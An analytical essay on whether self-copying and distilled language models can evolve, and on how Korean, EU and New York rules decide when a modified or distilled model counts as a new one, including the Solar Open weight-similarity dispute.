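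Freezing is also a more general problem. Selection tends to lower mutation rates because most mutations are harmful. In organisms the rate can't reach zero, but a model can copy its weights perfectly. Hintze concludes that such a model replicates without evolving, which is right for a lineage descended from a single model, since it has no source of new variation. But selection can still act on differences that already exist, as in the two-type model from the start of this discussion, where both types copy themselves exactly and one still spreads.

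### Teaching a real language model

These models could do little besides reproduce. For a more realistic test, Hintze distilled Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a public language model, into the randomly initialised student whose corpus was larger than its weights. The student also trained directly on the genome so that it could pass the genome on.

Hintze measured how much of the parent's ability reached the student with

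$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{chance}}{\text{parent's score} - \text{chance}}$$

If guessing scores 25 per cent on a test, the parent scores 65 and the student scores 38, the student has recovered 13 of the parent's 40 points above guessing, or about a third. The student recovered roughly that share across seven tests after 2 billion tokens of the parent's text. It reproduced the genome much more successfully. After about 1 billion tokens, most of the genomes it wrote out worked, and many were exact.

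The student kept a larger share of the facts its parent was surest of than of the other facts. Its predictions also matched the parent's less well on text unlike the parent's own writing, a loss of the same kind as model collapse. More training might have closed some of the gap. The best-fitting curve levels off at a recovery of 41 per cent, give or take 9, but a straight line fits nearly as well, so these results can't show where recovery would stop. The parent had trained on about 36 trillion tokens, 18,000 times as many as the student. The student also saw no ordinary text, although Lu and Liu found that mixing ordinary text with a teacher's outputs usually works better than using the outputs alone. The student's poor recovery is therefore weak evidence about how much a fresh start loses when the student is trained properly.

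Hintze could not test whether selection would improve such models. Making one student took about two days on a data-centre chip. Hintze estimated that training a hundred students on 10 billion tokens each would take four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card.

The parent model, Qwen3-0.6B, is too small to write a working genome, so Hintze fine-tuned it to recite one. When Hintze asked other models to write a genome, five of nine leading models and two of seven mid-sized public ones succeeded, but none of eighteen smaller ones did. The smallest that succeeded had 27 billion weights. Models small enough to copy by teaching with little compute therefore can't currently design the copying process.

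### Fine-tuned copies and Lamarck

Hintze did not test copying the weights and fine-tuning the copy, the method closest to what developers do every day. In Hintze's version, the lineage would also inherit a training corpus that varies from one generation to the next. Hintze suggests calling this "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution. The label refers to the inheritance of acquired traits, and a copy of a fine-tuned model begins with everything its parent learned.

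Calling the fine-tuning of a copied model "self-modification" confuses how offspring inherit with whether there are any offspring. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so fine-tuned copies could meet them by inheriting learned weights. The term fits only when a model is trained without being copied first. If it also fit fine-tuned copies, they would fall outside Darwinian evolution, and the permissive view would lose its main argument.

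Gilestro's lineages come close to the method that Hintze left out, since each child went on training its parent's adapter. Gilestro also compares this to Lamarck's theory, and adds that a weight file makes such inheritance trivial. In a further trial, a copy of the best lineage replaced the worst after every generation. This selection raised accuracy early on but made almost no difference by the end (80.4 per cent, against 79.6 without it). Selection had few differences to act on, because every lineage eventually learned the same six skills, and a single model taught all six also reached about 80 per cent. The experiment shows that learned skills can pass down a line of modified copies. It is still unknown whether such a line would evolve if its training corpus varied.

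Researchers who evolve simulated robots have compared the two kinds of inheritance more directly. In *Lamarck's Revenge*, Eiben (2023) reports that newborn robots did better when they inherited what their parents had learned, because the inherited controls suited their bodies. But *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) found comparable performance whether networks passed on or discarded the weights they had learned.

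### Did the bottleneck make the difference?

Hintze's results support the general conclusion that the way a model reproduces affects what can evolve. A text genome could lose a network component that inherited weights would have made permanent, and teaching passed on the genome far better than it passed on knowledge. The results are much weaker evidence that the bottleneck explains the most striking contrast, between the perfect controller and the stalled populations. Both involved the same game, but several things besides the method of inheritance also differed.

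| | Lineage with the perfect controller | Populations that inherited weights |
|---|---|---|
| Source of mutations | Sampling errors, mostly in the controller | Random noise, anywhere in the weights |
| Selection | Best-scoring working child out of 20 | Parents drawn at random, with better odds for higher scores |
| Number of runs | One lineage | 400 populations |
| Controller's form in the text | 64 single letters | 64 groups of eight letters, read by majority |

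The populations that inherited weights had plenty of mutations. The successful lineage tried about 20 children at each of 107 steps, with about 4 changed letters per child, for a total of roughly 8,600 changes. At the highest mutation rate, a full population that inherited weights made that many changes in about 80 generations. But Hintze had aimed the successful lineage's mutations at the controller, which was a better target.

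A control experiment in the same study supports the same conclusion. Hintze ran the same search on the 64 letters alone, using an ordinary program instead of a language model to make the changes. These simulated lineages averaged 89 per cent after 25 steps, while the real lineage had reached 87.5. Growing a new network in every generation had not sped up the search. The box could read each controller straight from the text before training the child.

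Self-copying programs can learn a task even when their mutations are undirected. Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with random machine-code programs of 32 bytes and let them mutate and interact. Programs that solved a mathematical problem got more chances to interact. Copying and problem-solving evolved together, although both had to fit into the same 32 bytes. These programs weren't neural networks, so the result doesn't show that Hintze's populations could have succeeded, but it is evidence against undirected mutation being the only reason they failed.

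### Noise in small and large models

The size of Hintze's models may also have mattered. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the weights of trained language models and counted how often the altered copy did better at a task than the original. The share of improved copies rose steadily with model size across a range of 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Most of the improved copies got better at one task and worse at others.

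Gan and Isola trained a small network to predict curves and found useful variants nearby only if the network had first learned several kinds of curve. Hintze's founding model was a poor candidate for having useful variants nearby because it had only 10,761 weights and had learned a single text.

Larger models may not solve the whole problem. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar search with 300 noisy copies of each model. On school mathematics problems, the search found improved copies of 12 of the 18 models. But it found no improved copies of any model for the three behaviours that tolerated the least change in the weights. Writing a long program without a single fatal error may well be such a behaviour, though the study didn't test it.

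Whether noise is useful can also depend on the method of selection. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that a language model could improve even when every noisy copy of it was worse than the original. The training method combines evidence from all the copies about which changes help, then adjusts the parent. A scheme that had to pick one of those copies as the next parent would have produced a worse model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used the same approach to fine-tune every weight in models with billions of weights. The copies in this method are closer to test runs than to offspring, because all of them contribute to a single successor.

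Ordinary fine-tuning is even less like Hintze's random changes. It uses the model's errors to calculate which way each weight should move, so it is much less likely to wreck the model. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) explores another alternative to random changes, in which a model edits its own weights. This ability appeared only at scale. The collapse of tiny networks under random noise is therefore very weak evidence against counting fine-tuned copies as offspring that can evolve.

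### A cleaner test

An experiment to isolate the bottleneck would have to change only how the child begins. *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026), a study of simulated robots, is a good guide. Each robot had a body of soft blocks, controlled by a small network of 321 numbers. In every generation the robots had 50 attempts to learn to move. Some children then inherited the numbers their parents had learned, while others inherited the numbers their parents had started with, with small mutations. The rules for evolving bodies, the tasks and the method of selection were the same in both cases.

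Inheriting learned control helped on rough ground, however much the ground changed between generations. It hurt when the goal switched between left and right every generation, probably because children inherited movements that took them the wrong way. When the robots got a sensor that showed the right direction, inheriting learned control was better again. De Bruin and colleagues conclude that discarding what the parent learned helps only if the next task conflicts with the last one and the robot can't detect which task it has.

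A version for language models could give every model its own training corpus. Each child would inherit its parent's corpus, with a few documents swapped at random, and train on it. The groups would differ only in the child's starting weights.

| Group | The child's starting weights | What it inherits from its parent |
|---|---|---|
| Continued | The parent's trained weights | Weights and corpus |
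| Returned | The weights of the first model in the experiment | Corpus |
| Rebuilt | New random weights | Corpus |

An outside program would do all the copying and selecting. Mutations could not break the copying process, as they often did in Hintze's populations, and nobody would have to build a model that replicates itself.

A fresh start usually erases both what the parent learned and the general abilities of the first model. Children in the returned group lose everything their parents learned but keep those general abilities. If returned and rebuilt lineages both outperformed continued ones, the benefit would come from discarding the parent's changes, and random weights would be unnecessary. If only the rebuilt lineages did better, random initialisation would matter in itself.

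The experiment should vary the narrowness of the bottleneck separately from the fresh start, by running each group with both a small and a large corpus. It should also switch partway through to a task that conflicts with the first, since the robot study suggests that a fresh start would help most after such a change. If Dawkins's redesign argument is right, rebuilt lineages should eventually reach scores that continued ones can't. If continued lineages do just as well on both tasks, a fresh start isn't necessary for this kind of adaptation.

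The experiment should control for the amount of training, because a continued model in generation 20 has had twenty rounds of it, while a rebuilt one has had only its own. One version should give every child the same amount of computing, and another should give rebuilt children enough extra training to match the total for continued models of the same generation.

The first version looks feasible with small models. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 10 million weights needs about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations to train on 200 million tokens. Twenty populations of 20 models, each lasting 50 generations, would need 20,000 children and about $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ operations for each group and corpus size. That is roughly enough to train 33 of Hintze's Qwen students, and would take about two months on one data-centre chip if small models used it as efficiently.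 Matching the total training would require about 25 times as much computation for the rebuilt group, because the training each child needs would grow with every generation, reaching fifty rounds' worth in the last.

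## Partly new models and the lines officials have drawn

Many commercial models fall between a full rebuild and a simple modification. Some keep only part of an older model's weights, and others get their weights from one developer and their training text from another. Officials have still had to classify these models, because public money, legal duties and fines depend on whether a model counts as new.

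### Pruned, re-taught and part-frozen models

The chip company NVIDIA makes small language models by cutting down large ones. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) began with Nemotron-4 15B, which has 15 billion weights. They ran a small sample of text through it, measured how strongly each part responded, and removed the parts that mattered least. They then retrained what was left to match the original model's outputs. The resulting Minitron models had about 8 billion and 4 billion weights. Retraining the larger one took 94 billion tokens, compared with the 8 trillion used to train the original. In 2025 NVIDIA used the same approach to cut a Nemotron Nano 2 model from 12 billion weights to 9 billion.

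Every weight a Minitron model starts with comes from its parent, so the model is not the fresh start that Dawkins's redesign argument requires, even though its architecture is different. It is more like a cutting from a plant than a seedling. The method takes little compute because it reuses the parent's weights instead of training new ones from scratch.

The Qwen models that got part of their style from DeepSeek-R1 belong to a set of six that DeepSeek released alongside R1 in January 2025, with names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Four began as Alibaba's Qwen models and two as Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek fine-tuned them on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that R1 had worked through.

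R1 influenced these models, much as Instella-MoE's two teachers influenced that model, but it isn't their parent. R1's text only adjusted weights that Qwen's developers had already trained. In Venter's bacterium, by contrast, a laboratory-made genome completely replaced the old one. Godfrey-Smith thought that bacterium had a formal parent and a material parent, the roles R1 and Qwen would have if the cases were alike.

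The third kind of mixed model joins new weights to frozen ones. A model that answers questions about pictures usually has an encoder, which turns each picture into lists of numbers, and a language model that works with those numbers. Developers can take a trained encoder from another model, freeze it, and train the rest. The Korean company Naver Cloud presented a model of this type, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, in December 2025. Digital Today reports that the model's vision encoder came from Qwen 2.5, while Naver said it had built the core of the model from scratch.

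| Model | What starts from random weights | What arrives already trained | Verdict under the strict criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron | Nothing | The parts of the parent that survive pruning | Modified |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Nothing | A whole Qwen or Llama model | Modified |
| HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think | The core, by Naver's account | The vision encoder | The core passes, but the whole does not |

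The last row shows a gap in the criterion, which doesn't cover a successor whose parts begin in different ways. A grafted apple tree, with roots from one tree and branches from another, raises the same problem. On a strict reading, any finished structure from an older model rules out a fresh start, so a model with a million inherited weights and thirty billion new ones would count as a modification of whichever model supplied the million. Judging each part separately seems more sensible, although a funding agency still has to decide about the whole.

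### Korea's rule on starting weights

South Korea's government faced that decision in a competition to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt. Five teams took part, with public support that included computing power. The Ministry of Science and ICT had stressed that a fine-tuned foreign model would not qualify. At a briefing on 15 January 2026, transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the ministry said its core requirement was that a team initialise the weights and then form them through its own training.

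This is very close to the fresh-start half of the bottleneck criterion, but it doesn't include the other half, because a requirement about weights does not limit how much text from older models a team can train on.

The first public dispute concerned Solar Open 100B, a model with 100 billion weights from the start-up Upstage. On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, the head of another AI start-up, alleged that it was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko compared the two models' LayerNorm weights and found them 96.8 per cent similar in certain sections. LayerNorm is a component that keeps the numbers passing through a network in a workable range.

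Upstage held a public check the next day. Digital Today reports that about 70 people from industry and government attended and about 2,000 watched online at the same time. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints, which can be good evidence that a model was trained from scratch. A model with random weights and Solar Open's vocabulary of 196,000 tokens should start with a penalty of about $\ln 196{,}000 \approx 12.2$ per token. A copied model would usually start much lower. The checkpoints should then show the weights moving steadily from random values to their final ones.

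On 3 January Ko apologised for publishing the allegation before checking it further. The ministry later concluded that every team except Naver had designed its own model and trained its own weights. It also noted criticism of how Upstage and SK Telecom, another contestant, had credited outside work. Experts broadly saw this as an ethical shortcoming that didn't affect whether the teams passed.

### Why 96.8 per cent meant so little

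Ko had used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. LayerNorm's scaling weights usually start at exactly 1 and often stay positive, so any two such lists point in roughly the same direction. Suppose that one model has the weights $A$ and another has the weights $B$:

$$A = (1.2,\ 0.8,\ 1.2,\ 0.8) \qquad B = (1.2,\ 1.2,\ 0.8,\ 0.8)$$

Their cosine similarity is

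$$\frac{A \cdot B}{\|A\|\,\|B\|} = \frac{4.00}{4.16} \approx 0.96$$

Yet knowing that a weight in $A$ is above average doesn't help predict whether the matching weight in $B$ is. The Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average before comparing them, is exactly zero. In general, two unrelated lists with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18 have a cosine similarity of about 97 per cent.

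Upstage made the same argument. In The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*, the company reports that the patterns no longer matched when it repeated the comparison with Pearson correlations. Upstage had an obvious interest in that result, but the cosine measure is flawed whether or not Upstage's report is accurate.

Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. Kim pointed out that the LayerNorm weights in question made up about 0.0004 per cent of the model, or some 400,000 numbers, and concluded that the other 99.9996 per cent was completely different. That doesn't follow, because Ko's comparison hadn't shown anything about the rest. Kim also said that only 41 per cent of Solar Open's vocabulary appeared in the other model's, whereas related tokenizers generally share over 70 per cent. This is evidence of a separate tokenizer, but not of separate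 weights. Instella-MoE used DeepSeek's tokenizer, and its developers still trained it from random weights.

### Testing for independent training

A better test compares how similar two models are with how similar they would be by chance. Zhu and colleagues (2025) developed one in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. The test works because the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, doesn't change the network's outputs.

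Random initialisation doesn't favour any order, and neither does ordinary training. If two models started from independent random weights, then a reshuffled version of the first model was just as likely to arise as the actual one. A tester can therefore make $T$ reshuffled copies of the first model, measure how similar each is to the second, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies at least as similar as the original}}{1 + T}$$

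If the models are independent, the original should not stand out from its reshuffled copies. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, each neuron still resembles its counterpart in the same position, and shuffling removes that resemblance. With 99 copies, the lowest possible $p$ is 0.01.

The four LayerNorm weights above show why this works. There are six ways to arrange the two high and two low values in $A$, and five of them are at least as similar to $B$ as the actual arrangement, so the 96 per cent similarity is ordinary. If $A$ had its high values in the same two places as $B$, only one arrangement in six would match that well. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so a matching order is extremely unlikely by chance.

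Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 public models and correctly identified every pair that was not independent. Their $p$-values are valid whatever data the models trained on. A randomly initialised student should therefore pass as independent even if it learned everything from its teacher's text, so the tests check only for a fresh start. They can also be too strict, because two models that started from the same random values could fail even if neither had inherited anything learned.

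A dishonest developer could defeat the simple test by shuffling the neurons of a stolen model, so Zhu and colleagues made a second test that first pairs up neurons by how they respond to the same inputs. It doesn't give exact probabilities, but it works even when the architecture has changed, and it can be applied to separate parts of a model. They used it to identify which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta had made by pruning. A test like this would suit mixed models better than a single similarity score for the whole model.

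### Naver's frozen encoders

Naver disclosed in its technical report that its video and audio encoders used an existing open model's weights unchanged, so nobody needed a statistical test to establish the borrowing. The ministry eliminated Naver on that basis. Naver had described its vision encoder as an "optic nerve" that turns images into signals the model can use. After the dispute began, it also told the ministry that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed ones made up a small share of the system, but this explanation came too late to affect the result.

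The ministry's reasons don't all support the same rule. Its core requirement was that a team initialise the weights itself, which rules out any borrowed encoder, frozen or not. But officials also said that using outside encoders was common, and that the problem here was Naver leaving the weights frozen. That suggests a team could have borrowed the encoder if it had trained it further. Further training would make no difference under the bottleneck criterion, because a fine-tuned encoder also starts with finished structure.

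For later rounds, the ministry planned to vary scores by how much of the training a team had done itself. This made a fixed line partly a matter of degree, as in Godfrey-Smith's account of reproduction, though the ministry still required direct training as a minimum. In October, Lee (2026) reported in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage were still competing, and that the government expected to choose two finalists in February.

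### One training run, one model

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations pose systemic risk, and their providers must also assess and reduce that risk. To apply these rules, officials need to be able to tell when a modified model counts as a new one.

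The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. Anything the provider later develops from that run counts as the same model, whether or not the model is already on sale. The Commission explains in its FAQ that it chose this broad definition to give companies legal certainty, because it is currently hard to say which modifications should count as making a new model. A release that a company advertises as a new model may therefore legally be the same model as an earlier release.

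On this reading, the Minitron models and the larger model from which NVIDIA cut them are one model in three sizes. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's draft and final texts, notes that in the draft a provider's own modifications could create a new model. The final version applies the test for new models only to modifications by outsiders.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign is that the modification took more than a third as much computing as the original training. The European Commission expects few modifications to reach that level at present. A company whose modification does reach it normally has to document only its own changes and data, but if the original model posed systemic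 risk, the company takes on the full duties for such models.

The guidelines estimate training compute for many language models as six operations per weight per token. Suppose that a model has 8 billion weights and its provider trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

$$C \approx 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

A third of that is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$, which is enough to train the same model on another 5 trillion tokens.

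| Further training from the finished weights | Operations | If the original provider does it | If an outside company does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | $4.8 \times 10^{20}$ | Same model | The company does not become a provider |
| 4 trillion tokens | $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ | Same model | The company does not become a provider |
| 6 trillion tokens | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ | Same model | The company becomes the provider of the modified model |

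In the last row, both companies could perform the same calculations and finish with identical weights, but one would have the same model as before and the other would be responsible for a modified one.

The answer can also depend on what the outsider knows. If a company can't find out or estimate how much computing was used to train the original model, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, which the 8-billion-weight model would reach after about 700 billion tokens. The company that trained on 4 trillion tokens would then count as a provider after all.

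Most of the mixed cases fall far below the one-third threshold. Even if each of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples had been 10,000 tokens long and the models had seen each one three times, they would have trained on only 24 billion tokens. Qwen2.5 had trained on 18 trillion, about 750 times as many. A long chain of modifications could also stay under the threshold. If five companies in a row each added a quarter of the original computing, none would reach a third, but the last model would have had more than twice as much training as the original.

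### How the Commission counts inherited computing

The Commission comes closer to the bottleneck criterion when it works out which models pass $10^{25}$ operations. If a developer starts from existing weights, the computing that produced them counts towards the new total. A developer that distils a student doesn't have to count the computing that trained the teacher, but must count the computing used to generate the teacher's text, including any text the developer discards, unless that text is publicly accessible.

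Suppose training a teacher model with 400 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens took $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations. A student model with 70 billion weights also trains on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of which the teacher generated privately. Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token.

| Source of computing | Student starts from random weights | Student starts from pruned teacher weights |
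|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | Not counted | $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Generating the teacher's text | $0.08 \times 10^{25}$ | $0.08 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Training the student | $0.42 \times 10^{25}$ | $0.42 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Total | $0.5 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{25}$ |

Random initialisation effectively restarts the count of computing, so the first student has half the computing needed for the presumption of systemic risk and the second has almost three times as much. The two could still have the same size, the same teacher and nearly the same abilities.

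The guidelines don't resolve whether the first student is a separate model if the teacher's own provider makes it. A large pre-training run from random weights would seem to start a new lifecycle. But the Commission names distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where a model ends, and it treats whatever the provider develops downstream of the first run as the same model.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mostly to delay and simplify other rules. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary of the amendments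 by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists no changes to the lifecycle or one-third rules.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

The amount of computing used to modify a model is only a stand-in for how much the model has changed. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) suggested two ways to measure the change in a model's behaviour directly. They concluded that there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a distinct one, and left the threshold to policymakers.

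The first scores both models on several broad abilities and adds up the differences. If the original scores 3, 4, 2 and 5 and the altered model scores 4, 4, 2 and 3, the distance is 1 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 3. The second compares their answers to individual multiple-choice questions, using a measure by Goel and colleagues that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

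Here $c_{\text{observed}}$ is how often the models agree, and $c_{\text{expected}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. If both are right 80 per cent of the time on questions with four options, they should agree on about 65 per cent. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, $\kappa$ is about 0.71. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first measure, because general-purpose models are supposed to handle a wide range of tasks. Under either measure, a rebuilt student could count as the old model if it behaved enough like its teacher, and a heavily fine-tuned copy could count as a new one. The bottleneck criterion would class the student as new and the copy as the old model.

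Tests of behaviour can also miss differences that matter, such as the hidden Korean in one of Lee and colleagues' two nearly identical students.

### Distilled models in New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at first treated distillation in the opposite way from the Commission. The Act applies to developers of "frontier models", which it originally defined as models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that this definition also covered models made from these by "knowledge distillation", if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. The Act defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

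Under that clause, a student could have its teacher's legal status without sharing any of its weights. The clause didn't distinguish between a student that started from random weights and one that started as another company's model. A student larger than its teacher, like the one Lu and Liu trained, would have fallen outside the definition.

Lawmakers removed the distillation clause before it could take effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended Act follows California's definition and drops the clause and the $100 million condition. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

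Suppose a developer distils a frontier model into a student with 70 billion weights, using 15 trillion tokens. Training the student takes $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about 6 per cent of the $10^{26}$ threshold. The original Act would have covered the student if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The amended Act counts the student as a frontier model only if its own training passes the threshold.

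A fine-tuned copy of a frontier model stays above California's threshold, because the state's definition adds the computing used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training run. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a provision on modified copies from the terms agreed when the governor first signed the New York bill. Under that provision, a developer who reports an incident with a frontier model that an unaffiliated company has modified may explain the limits of its own knowledge. The provision still treats the modified copy as a frontier model.

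### Independence, responsibility and risk

Korea's rule is meant to secure independence. The ministry wanted teams to learn how to train a large model instead of "free-riding on someone else's training experience". Requiring random initialisation serves that purpose fairly well, because a team then has to do the training itself. But a team could start from random weights, train on a foreign model's answers and still depend heavily on that model. To secure independence, a rule would have to cover data as well as weights, whereas the bottleneck criterion is supposed to allow a successor to learn from its parent.

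The EU's lifecycle and one-third rules assign responsibility. The original provider knows how it trained the model and can document later changes, while an outsider who retrains the model heavily may change its risks in ways the provider couldn't foresee. It makes sense for duties to depend on who did the work, but biological individuality can't depend on that. A strawberry runner doesn't become a separate plant because a neighbour planted it. The Commission's single model with many versions is a little like an aspen grove, but its boundary depends partly on who modifies the model.

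The computing thresholds and New York's abandoned clause are about risk. A student model that starts from random weights can still learn dangerous skills from an unfiltered teacher. The abandoned clause covered that possibility. The Commission's way of counting computing can miss it, but the Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk when its computing is below the threshold.

The strongest official support for drawing the line at random weights therefore comes from Korea's entry requirement and from the way the Commission and California count computing. In each case, the line depends on who did the work or how much training went into a model. None of the rules depends on whether the result is an offspring, so a permissive biologist could accept all of them and still count every fine-tuned copy as a new individual. A defender of the bottleneck criterion can still point out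 that officials found starting weights a useful and checkable fact.
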